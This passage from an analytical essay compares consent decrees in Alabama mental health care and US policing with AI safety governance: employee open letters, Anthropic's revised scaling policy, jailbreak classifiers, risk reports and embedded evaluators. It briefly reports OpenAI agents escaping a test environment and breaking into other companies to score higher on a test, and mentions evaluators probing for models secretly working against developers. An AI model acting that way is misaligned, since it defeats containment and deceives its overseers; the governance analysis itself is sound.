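None of these studies took place inside an AI developer, so their lessons for the security lead are informed guesses. The lead could begin by working out whose daily work the test will change. At the invented company, this includes the engineers who set up the testers' access, the product staff who control the launch date and whoever has to repair the faults. The lead should find at least one supporter in each group and bring them together before meeting the sceptics. Kellogg's findings suggest that junior staff will say little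 in front of people who can harm their careers, which is a reason to meet separately first even if inviting everyone may seem fairer. The supporters can also settle practical details, such as who answers the testers' questions at the weekend.

Opponents may then try to win back the most respected supporter. They might tell an experienced engineer that real engineers ship products and leave testing to the cautious types in the safety team. The lead can weaken this appeal by letting engineers present the test as good engineering, even if the safety team gets less credit.

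The lead also needs evidence that doesn't depend on people with a reason to hide problems. For example, the testers could send their full report directly to the bank, and the company could record when the testers received access and which faults it repaired. This is much easier to arrange before the first test than after an embarrassing one. Such monitoring isn't always essential. Advent changed without time sheets, but it had a determined group of reformers in every role and an upcoming accreditation visit.

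After winning with the bank's clause, the lead may stop explaining why the test matters. An engineer who knows only that a contract requires the test then has no reason to do more than the contract says. Giving engineers some say in what the testers look for might help, although the case of the surgical chiefs suggests it may not help much.

All of this takes time. Even with supportive directors and extra staff, Advent needed more than ten months to get doctors to pass on routine work in the evening. The first outside test will probably be poor, so the lead should make sure the company has already agreed to a second.

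## When reformers help to create the requirement

The university safety managers described earlier made good use of a settlement that the Environmental Protection Agency had already obtained. Some officials get involved sooner, welcoming a lawsuit against their own institution or asking the government to investigate it, because they want what a court is likely to order.

### A friendly defendant in Alabama

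In the summer of 1970 the Alabama legislature cut the budget of the state's mental health department. The commissioner, Stonewall Stickney, laid off 99 employees at Bryce Hospital, which had about 5,000 patients. Department employees and patients' guardians sued together, as the judge noted in his first ruling in *Wyatt v. Stickney* (Johnson, 1971). The lead plaintiff was Ricky Wyatt, a 15-year-old whom the state had confined for "delinquency" without any psychiatric diagnosis. His aunt worked at Bryce and was about to lose her job, according to *The Legacy of Wyatt* (2003).

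The suit was mainly about the layoffs and mentioned harm to patients only in passing. Judge Frank Johnson thought the state could dismiss staff to save money, but he worried about the patients, so the lawyers rewrote the case around them. In March 1971 he ruled that people whom a state confines for treatment have a constitutional right to treatment that gives them a realistic chance of improving. Bryce was far from providing it. According to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wyatt v. Stickney*, only three doctors with any psychiatric training worked in its treatment programmes, and Alabama spent $6 a day on each patient, against a national average of $15.

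Johnson regarded Stickney as a progressive administrator who was a defendant only as a matter of form. Stickney helped write the minimum standards that Johnson issued in April 1972. The standards drew on Stickney's paper about the goals of a mental health department and on guidelines that he and a deputy had proposed earlier. Many of Stickney's ideas became part of a federal court order just after the legislature had cut his budget.

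Stickney hadn't arranged the lawsuit, however, and it began as an attack on layoffs he had ordered. The label "friendly lawsuit" fits him for about two years, but it doesn't fit the state of Alabama. His superiors, Governor George Wallace and the state's Mental Health Board, appealed against the standards in May 1972. They lost in 1974, by which time the case bore the name of another commissioner. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that in the 1990s later defendants tried to have a new judge disqualified and appealed against an injunction about physical and sexual abuse by staff.

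Winning the order also didn't produce the money to carry it out, and the department couldn't recruit enough professionals to meet the required ratio of doctors to patients. By 1975 the court had released more than half of the patients. In 1977 Johnson appointed a monitor for one hospital after reports that employees were physically abusing patients. In 1995 another judge found that the state was still failing about 30 per cent of the standards. The case ended in December 2003, after 33 years and more than $15 million in litigation fees. By then the department had written the standards into its own manual.

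### Police chiefs who wanted supervision

A 1994 federal law lets the US attorney general sue a police force that has a pattern of violating people's constitutional rights. Most of these cases end in a negotiated settlement, often a consent decree. For *Structural Reform Litigation in American Police Departments* (2015), Rushin contacted 74 people who had played a substantial part in such cases and interviewed 35 of them, all Justice Department lawyers, monitors or police officials. He didn't interview frontline officers, and he offers only hypotheses about what makes decrees work.

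Some of the chiefs had asked for federal intervention. In November 1998 the Washington Post reported that police in Washington, D.C. had shot and killed more people per resident in the 1990s than the police of any other large American city. Two months later the city's mayor and its police chief, Charles Ramsey, asked the Justice Department to review the force, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. *How the DOJ Reforms a Police Department Like Ferguson* (Childress, 2015) quotes Ramsey's later claim that without the resulting agreement with the Justice Department, the union would have resisted his changes "and we would not have obtained the funding". Ramsey called the agreement a consent decree, although no court supervised it.

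The union and the budget are also the two main obstacles in Rushin's account. Most states require a police force to bargain with the union before it changes working conditions, which can include how it disciplines officers or records their use of force. Under a federal settlement, a chief can argue that the Constitution requires the change. In Los Angeles a court stopped the union from intervening to block the settlement, and in Washington the union's complaint about a new system for spotting problem officers "went nowhere".

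A decree can also secure money for reform. Rushin estimates that the Los Angeles decree cost at least $100 million, though Childress gives $15 million, which may cover only part of the work. Rushin doubts that the city's politicians would have spent so much on preventing misconduct if they had been free to refuse. One interviewee suggested that chiefs in cities short of money should consider inviting the Justice Department in. A decree can also protect reform staff from later cuts. In 2024, Chicago's mayor proposed a budget that reduced the police office responsible for reform, and the Illinois attorney general warned him that the city risked being held in contempt of court (*Proposed Cuts of Chicago Police Resources Could Violate Consent Decree*, Police Magazine, 2024).

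A court order doesn't give a poor city the money to carry it out. Camden, New Jersey, took in about $24 million in taxes in 2011, while its police force cost about $65 million. In a city like that, money for police reform has to come from schools, other services or higher taxes.

Nearly everyone Rushin interviewed said that support from police chiefs and local politicians was the best predictor of a reform's success. Putnam reached a similar conclusion about foreign pressure at the Bonn summit. This makes it harder to attribute the successes to outside investigators, because a chief who invites them might have changed a good deal without them. Ramsey's statement is direct evidence that he thought otherwise, but he was describing his own achievement.

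### What the Harvard study found in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) came under a consent decree in 2001, after a corruption scandal in its Rampart division. Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009), in *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, assessed the force eight years later for the Harvard Kennedy School. They combined police records, interviews and focus groups with surveys of residents, officers and people the police had recently arrested. They also watched officers at work and reviewed surveys from 1998 to 2007, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving*.

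Stone and colleagues found that the force had changed a great deal, especially in the previous four or five years. In their survey, 83 per cent of residents said that it was doing a good or excellent job. Violent crime had fallen by about a third during the decree. Many officers had feared that supervision would discourage active police work, but stops of drivers and pedestrians increased, by 35 per cent per officer between 2002 and 2008 according to Rushin. More stops could mean more harassment, so Stone and colleagues also checked whether arrests led to charges. Prosecutors filed felony charges in a growing share of them, which suggests that officers weren't making weak arrests to raise their totals.

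The study couldn't separate the effect of the decree from other changes in those years. Crime was falling in much of the country, and in 2002 the city had hired a new chief, William Bratton, who had served on the team monitoring the decree. Bratton requested the study, and a private foundation that supports the department paid for it, according to Police Magazine (2009). He and his colleagues hoped to use it to persuade a judge to end the decree. The study served the interests of the people it assessed, though that doesn't mean its figures are wrong.

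Rushin offers narrower evidence that seems more convincing. The decree set out how the LAPD had to handle complaints from the public, and auditors checked samples of the files. In 2005 they had serious concerns about 13 of 46 investigations. In the audit for 2010–11, 97 to 100 per cent of investigations passed each check of the interviews and other required steps. The LAPD also sent undercover testers to police stations to see whether officers would accept a complaint. The department could not have passed these checks just by writing a good policy.

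Lawsuit payouts also fell. The city paid about $13.2 million over civil rights and force cases filed in 2002, but only $3.3 million over those filed in 2006. Successful suits over traffic accidents, which the decree would not be expected to affect, stayed roughly level. Without figures from before 2002, Rushin can't tell whether the fall had started before the decree. If the city did save $10 million a year, it would have needed ten years to recover $100 million.

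Monitoring doesn't always work this well. In The Appeal's *My Year as a New Orleans Consent Decree Insider*, a former participant complains that officials who design the measures of success can count almost anything as success, and so make small changes while avoiding larger ones. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* finds it hard to conclude that Chicago's decree did the good its supporters promised. Both authors are arguing a case, from opposite political sides. But the first complaint should worry any advocate who expects a friendly regulator to settle the details with the organisation it regulates.

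### When the supervision ends

In 1997, Pittsburgh's police accepted the first consent decree under the 1994 law. The chief, Robert McNeilly, said that its demands "mirrored his own plans", and he continued the reforms after the union passed a vote of no confidence in him. Complaints to the American Civil Liberties Union about the police fell sharply. A new mayor, who sided with the union, dismissed McNeilly around the start of 2006. Complaints rose again, and in 2014 a later mayor said that the force might be "on the verge of another consent decree".

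Rushin dates the end of federal oversight to June 2005, but the Center for Public Integrity says that the decree was lifted in 2002 and that the force then started to slip. If most of the supervision ended in 2002, McNeilly continued for about three years without it, and losing him may have done more damage than losing the decree. If it ended in 2005, the force lost both within months of each other, and nobody can separate the effects of the two losses.

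What looks like a larger test came in May 2025, when the Justice Department under President Trump announced that it would drop the decrees it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville. It also said it would close investigations into six other police forces and withdraw its findings against them. Law360's *Trump DOJ's Shift Threatens To Upend Police Reform* presents the change as a danger to the whole approach.

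The Minneapolis and Louisville decrees are a poor test of whether reforms outlast a requirement, because judges hadn't yet approved them and there was no period of federal supervision to compare with what came next. Both mayors promised to continue the reforms. But Minneapolis already had a separate settlement with Minnesota's human rights department, which a state court can enforce. If its police keep improving, that may only show that one requirement can replace another. Louisville announced a local plan with its own monitor. Its case is more interesting because its leaders can change that plan themselves.

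Places that never reached a settlement had less to rely on. The Mississippi Free Press's *Trump Is Backing Away From Police Reform* describes one such place, Lexington, Mississippi, where local activist Cardell Wright sent the Justice Department a five-page letter in 2023. The department's investigators confirmed many of his complaints a year later. Wright had hoped the case would become an example for other small forces. Nearly half of America's roughly 18,000 police agencies have fewer than ten officers. He last spoke with federal officials in January 2025.

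A reformer who fears this kind of reversal can look for a second enforcer. Mazzone and Rushin (2020), in *State Attorneys General as Agents of Police Reform*, argue that states should do more of the enforcement, partly because the Justice Department has never had the resources to pursue many cases. The attorney general who warned Chicago's mayor about his budget was a state official, so a change of president didn't end that city's decree.

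### The objection on behalf of voters

Suppose a mayor wants to spend more on police training, but the council refuses. A civil rights group sues the city, and the mayor's lawyers agree to a settlement that requires the training for ten years. The mayor then loses the next election to someone who campaigned against the programme. Because of the settlement, the new mayor has to ask a judge before cancelling a programme that a mayor could ordinarily cancel alone.

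Michael McConnell, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, objected to such arrangements in *Why Hold Elections?* (1987). When an elected official's term ends, a successor can normally undo the official's policies, but a consent decree lets the official protect them. The plaintiffs and the official may also want the same thing, in which case nobody in the courtroom has a reason to argue that the law requires less or that the city needs the money for something else.

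The Supreme Court took up this concern in *Horne v. Flores* (2009). Families in Nogales, Arizona, had sued over poor teaching for pupils learning English, and a federal court had ordered the state to fund that instruction properly. Arizona's own officials disagreed about whether the order should continue. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a five-to-four majority, observed that officials sometimes agree to decrees that go well beyond federal law, or don't fight them very hard. He thought that some Arizona officials had welcomed the court's involvement because it could get them money that the legislature wouldn't approve. The majority held that judges must be flexible when a state asks for relief from such an order, and should end it once the state has found a lasting way to obey the law. The Nogales order followed a trial and wasn't a consent decree, but the majority's warning plainly applied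 to those too.

Defenders reply that a judge must approve a decree and is supposed to reject a settlement that is unfair, unlawful or collusive. They add that, since *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a government can ask a court to modify a decree when the facts or the law have changed significantly.

The first safeguard is weaker than it sounds. A judge learns about an agreement's faults mostly from people who oppose it, and two friendly parties won't point them out. The union in Los Angeles would have raised objections, but the court didn't let it intervene to block the deal. The Supreme Court has also allowed consent decrees to provide more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. The second safeguard has been more useful since *Horne*, but a newly elected government still has to hire lawyers and show why the decree should change.

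How much this matters depends on what the decree contains. Voters in Maricopa County, Arizona, elected Joe Arpaio as sheriff six times, despite persistent allegations that his deputies singled out Latinos, who made up about 30 per cent of the population. A majority has no right to authorise illegal stops, so a decree can forbid them without taking a legitimate decision away from voters. The objection is much stronger against a chief who gets a favourite computer system written into a settlement. Most decrees contain both kinds of measure. An official who wants to use a decree honestly could ask for a short list of legal duties, let opponents be heard before the judge signs, and set an expiry date for any other measures.

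### AI staff who ask for rules

Employees who ask a legislature to regulate their employer avoid most of this objection, because elected representatives decide whether to do it. These employees also have less control over the result than a police chief who negotiates a settlement.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed an open letter asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The signatories argued that powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could reasonably test for such dangers and guard against them.

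The employers disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill. So an Anthropic employee who signed was close to the company's position, while a current OpenAI employee who signed was publicly contradicting management.

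Newsom vetoed the bill later that month. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a less strict law, SB 53. The letter may have helped keep attention on the issue, but the bill's sponsor and several advocacy groups were pushing for a new law anyway, and nobody has shown that the employees' signatures were decisive.

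The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had far more signatories. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134, all from companies that build advanced AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

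The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). "Automated AI development" means using AI systems to build better AI systems. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

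The timing probably helped. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a locked test environment. They had then broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He also said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

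OpenAI's official statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was warm but vague. The company accepted that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future" and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on tools that could make this possible. It didn't say what would count as too fast, or promise to slow down before that point.

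With SB 1047, some employees wanted a rule that their bosses were resisting. Several people who signed the 2026 letter run companies or lead their research, and could order a good deal of caution themselves, but a chief executive who slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a rival. The "prisoner's dilemma" in the Axios headline is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do. An enforceable rule for every developer would remove that reason for refusing to slow down, much as Ramsey's agreement took away the city's reason for not paying.

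A less flattering reading is that a company that is ahead has something to gain from a rule that slows everyone, and that signing a request for tools that don't yet exist requires very little of it. The letter also contains no clause that a security lead could take to the lawyers, so at most the lead can remind an executive of having signed it.

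## A company's own published safety policy

The AI employees who signed those letters wanted government rules, but several developers have meanwhile written their own. The best-documented example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the person who led its largest revision has described the policy's effects inside the company.

### The original rule

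Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic mainly promised that if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, specific safeguards would have to be in place. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank because it didn't yet know what such powerful models would require.

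When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it said it had originally wanted the policy to be "an internal forcing function", so that staff would treat safeguards as requirements for training or launching a model. It had also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, and that evidence from its tests would persuade governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original policy.

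Anthropic's promise had a large audience, but until laws began to cover such policies, nobody could collect a penalty if the company broke it. In Schelling's house sale, the person who took the buyer's bet could collect if the buyer lost it.

Anthropic adjusted the policy from early on, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). After the first year, the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

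### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. On the day version 3.0 came out, he published a long personal account of what the old policy had done well and badly.

Karnofsky's main success story concerns *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to answer questions its developer wants it to refuse. To resist jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes back. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached its level of resistance without something very much like the policy.

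Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy, but building them was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. Anthropic also had to make sure partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal some would have made the effort and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak.

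Everyone knew from the policy that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who endangered it could expect an argument. A Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments and took part in decisions that might affect the goal. The published goal seems to have helped with the problem of coordination between departments described earlier, even without an outside enforcer. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

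In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the protection from its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A forcing function can get a safeguard built, but somebody still has to check that it works.

Karnofsky describes the policy's effect on security as mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work faster, which he considers good. It also concentrated effort on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the policy required. Some thought the safeguards had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, while others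 had an easier standard in mind.

A later announcement makes his worry about dull improvements look more serious. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei added that AI tools were finding problems on this scale throughout the industry, so the number doesn't show that Anthropic was unusually careless or that the policy was to blame.

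A report on the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic published in May 2025 had a subtler effect. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later discussed exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how they worked, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. An internal safety advocate can make this argument without the power to block the change. A head of product can still loosen a safeguard, but needs a reason that the company is willing to publish.

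### When admitting danger becomes too expensive

The higher safety levels caused more trouble. Anthropic had left them mostly undefined, but people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the use of models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

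He reports that this goal created much less urgency than ASL-3 had. Staff could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

The prospect of a pause also affected the people who had to judge how dangerous a model was. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but the evidence was often ambiguous enough that more than one decision would have been reasonable. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that the model had reached it, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

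An invented example shows how a stricter rule can lead to less protection. Suppose that a dangerous model without proper safeguards would cost the company 100, and that declaring a threshold crossed triggers measures that remove the danger. The company gains from making the declaration if

$$\text{chance that the model is dangerous} \times 100 > \text{cost of the measures}$$

If the measures are three months of extra work at a cost of 10, the company will make the declaration whenever the chance is above 10 per cent, but if they are a two-year pause at a cost of 80, it will do so only above 80 per cent. With a 40 per cent chance, only the milder rule leads to extra safeguards. With a 90 per cent chance, the company makes the declaration under either rule, and the pause may well be safer than three months of work.

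This can happen without anyone lying, because a team that knows how disruptive a declaration would be may ask for another round of tests instead. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest if the evidence stays ambiguous for a long time, as he expects. If clear proof of danger is likely to arrive early, the stricter rule looks better. Another possible solution is to keep the strict rule but let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

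Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious and achievable and will still look worthwhile if circumstances change. The jailbreak goal was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The security goal was too easy on one reading and too hard on another, and it may not have been the best use of people's time. The goals for the higher levels were out of reach.

His test is sensible, but somebody has to decide in advance what is achievable, and the people who know most about that may not want the work. The head of product in the invented case could sincerely say that three weeks of outside testing can't be done before the launch date.

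### What version 3.0 replaced and kept

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model reaches a high threshold | Anthropic must have matching safeguards, which implies a pause if it doesn't | Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but doesn't promise to adopt them alone |
| Safety goals | Whatever would keep the risk low | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, meant to be ambitious but achievable |
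| Risk assessment | Anthropic argues that a model is below the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the risk, whatever it is |

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and the idea of a forcing function. The Roadmap goals are not hard commitments, but the company promised to grade its progress in public. Karnofsky expects this to work because he thinks people were mainly responding to a goal that everyone knew their leaders supported. Embarrassment and bad performance reviews can still motivate them without the threat of a pause.

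In a small revision in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause. Later that month it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also published an updated policy on reporting violations, which lets employees ask informally whether something might break the rules. That could help an advocate who isn't ready to make an accusation.

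Anthropic has met some of its Roadmap goals. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays people to find faults. The company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026. Another goal, met by April, was to "launch" ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, and a company that sets and grades its own goals can always choose easy ones, though Anthropic then replaced this goal with more detailed ones.

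Outside reviewers have tested the Risk Reports more severely. In the first, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this, and METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to change the public version. But when the second report came out in August, the Trust had not used its new power to request a review, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, later covered the second report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

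Five days later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated in a new draft of its prospectus that it had met the threshold of AI helping to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. An earlier draft had warned that this might happen soon. The company based the new statement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026) that also credits a bot, quotes the filing and adds that Anthropic had written the day before that its newest model did not itself meet the threshold, although the company wasn't certain.

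This supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company will find it easier to admit danger if the admission doesn't oblige it to stop. In his view, declaring a similar threshold crossed under the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. But the new policy may not have been the only reason Anthropic was candid. Misleading investors can be illegal, and METR had just published its own doubts. The announcement also shows that the company gave up its promise to pause after crossing such a threshold when it rewrote the policy.

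In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described such steps as voluntary and wrote that he still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop or pause AI development altogether. A sceptic could reply that safety staff can't rely on a delay that depends on the chief executive's judgement.

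### Critics of the rewrite

Many critics had understood the promise to pause as the main point of the policy. They argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing under certain conditions if it can change the conditions whenever it likes. On this view, a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea when the time came, so the company should have described the policy as its current intention.

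The critics also said that people had relied on the promise. One reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI progress, and had invited the critic to hold the company to it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

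Others objected that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up a useful safeguard, its leaders should say so loudly and campaign for a pause that applied to everyone. To them, Karnofsky seemed to treat the lack of political support as a given, when AI companies had helped to create it.

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a commitment it could not back out of, and that the company is responsible for this. But he says he never expected such policies to lead to a voluntary pause. He wanted them to motivate staff, give governments something to build on and create agreement about the risks. The proposal he worked on with METR in 2023 even suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if less careful competitors were rushing ahead, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe.

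He also argues that a new kind of policy was bound to change a lot, and he was surprised that critics gave so few details of who had promised what to whom. He thinks waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics answered by quoting his own earlier description of these commitments, which said that companies would delay AI development "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. The same text also discussed escape clauses, so both sides can find support in it.

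Karnofsky's reply is more convincing about what the proposals contained than about what people understood. If employees did tell outsiders that the policy bound the company, an escape clause in a METR proposal doesn't change what those outsiders were told. One person who had disagreed with a leading sceptic about these policies conceded that the sceptic's view had held up better.

A policy that a company can rewrite still binds employees who can't rewrite it themselves. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. A product manager who wanted to launch a model in the meantime would have had to work within the existing policy. That may be enough for a safety advocate, because the person refusing a measure is usually well below the chief executive. The policy is much weaker when the company's leaders want to go ahead.

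### How much one insider's account can prove

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending a change he had led. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so his family has a large financial stake in it. Anthropic's share sale in November raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That newsletter is not a neutral source on Anthropic either, since its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, led a public statement criticising the company's risk-taking.

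His account also fits the rewrite suspiciously well, since Anthropic kept roughly the parts of the old policy that he says succeeded and dropped those that he says failed. A good revision may work that way, but someone who had already decided to drop the promise to pause would have told much the same story. Anthropic's official explanation agrees with his, but that adds little support because he helped write the new policy.

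Some of what he says is more credible because it is awkward for Anthropic. An employee who only wanted to make the company look good would be unlikely to volunteer that its risk assessors were under pressure to find its models safe. He also describes specific tasks and departments, so former employees could contradict him if he were wrong.

The hardest question is what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. If they copied Anthropic, the policy achieved even more than Karnofsky claims, but if they acted on the same worries about misuse, Anthropic would probably have built classifiers anyway. Comparing how early each company began resisting jailbreaks, and how thoroughly it does so, would help settle this.

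Comparable accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are hard to find. The most specific evidence from a former OpenAI executive is Mira Murati's disputed testimony, described earlier, that Altman told her a model could bypass an internal safety board. Altman attributed OpenAI's training pause in summer 2026 to the escape of its agents. Staff may have used the company's own framework to argue for the pause or to decide what to fix before training resumed, but it is unclear whether the framework played any part. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the lawsuit's allegations are true, a published framework did little to restrain the company.

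### Outside evaluators at a desk inside

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Such evaluators could in principle correct the distortion Karnofsky described, because they can examine the evidence without bearing the consequences of a pause.

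Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, even though it said that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture therefore has a reason not to upset a large client.

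The arrangement with METR looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require METR to black out passages in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks too much has been blacked out.

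In an earlier project with this kind of access, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that this review was separate from the new programme. He accepted that the company had removed a lot from the published version, which made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details could have helped others speed up too.

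Even METR may not be fully independent. Karnofsky warned in February that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as people at AI safety nonprofits, and could become major donors to the organisations that review the company. The November share sale probably worsened this problem, since it put a public price on employees' shares.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave each of four organisations a particular job. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire is analysing models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is checking the company's tests for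 deception, manipulation and cheating. Its work will last six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

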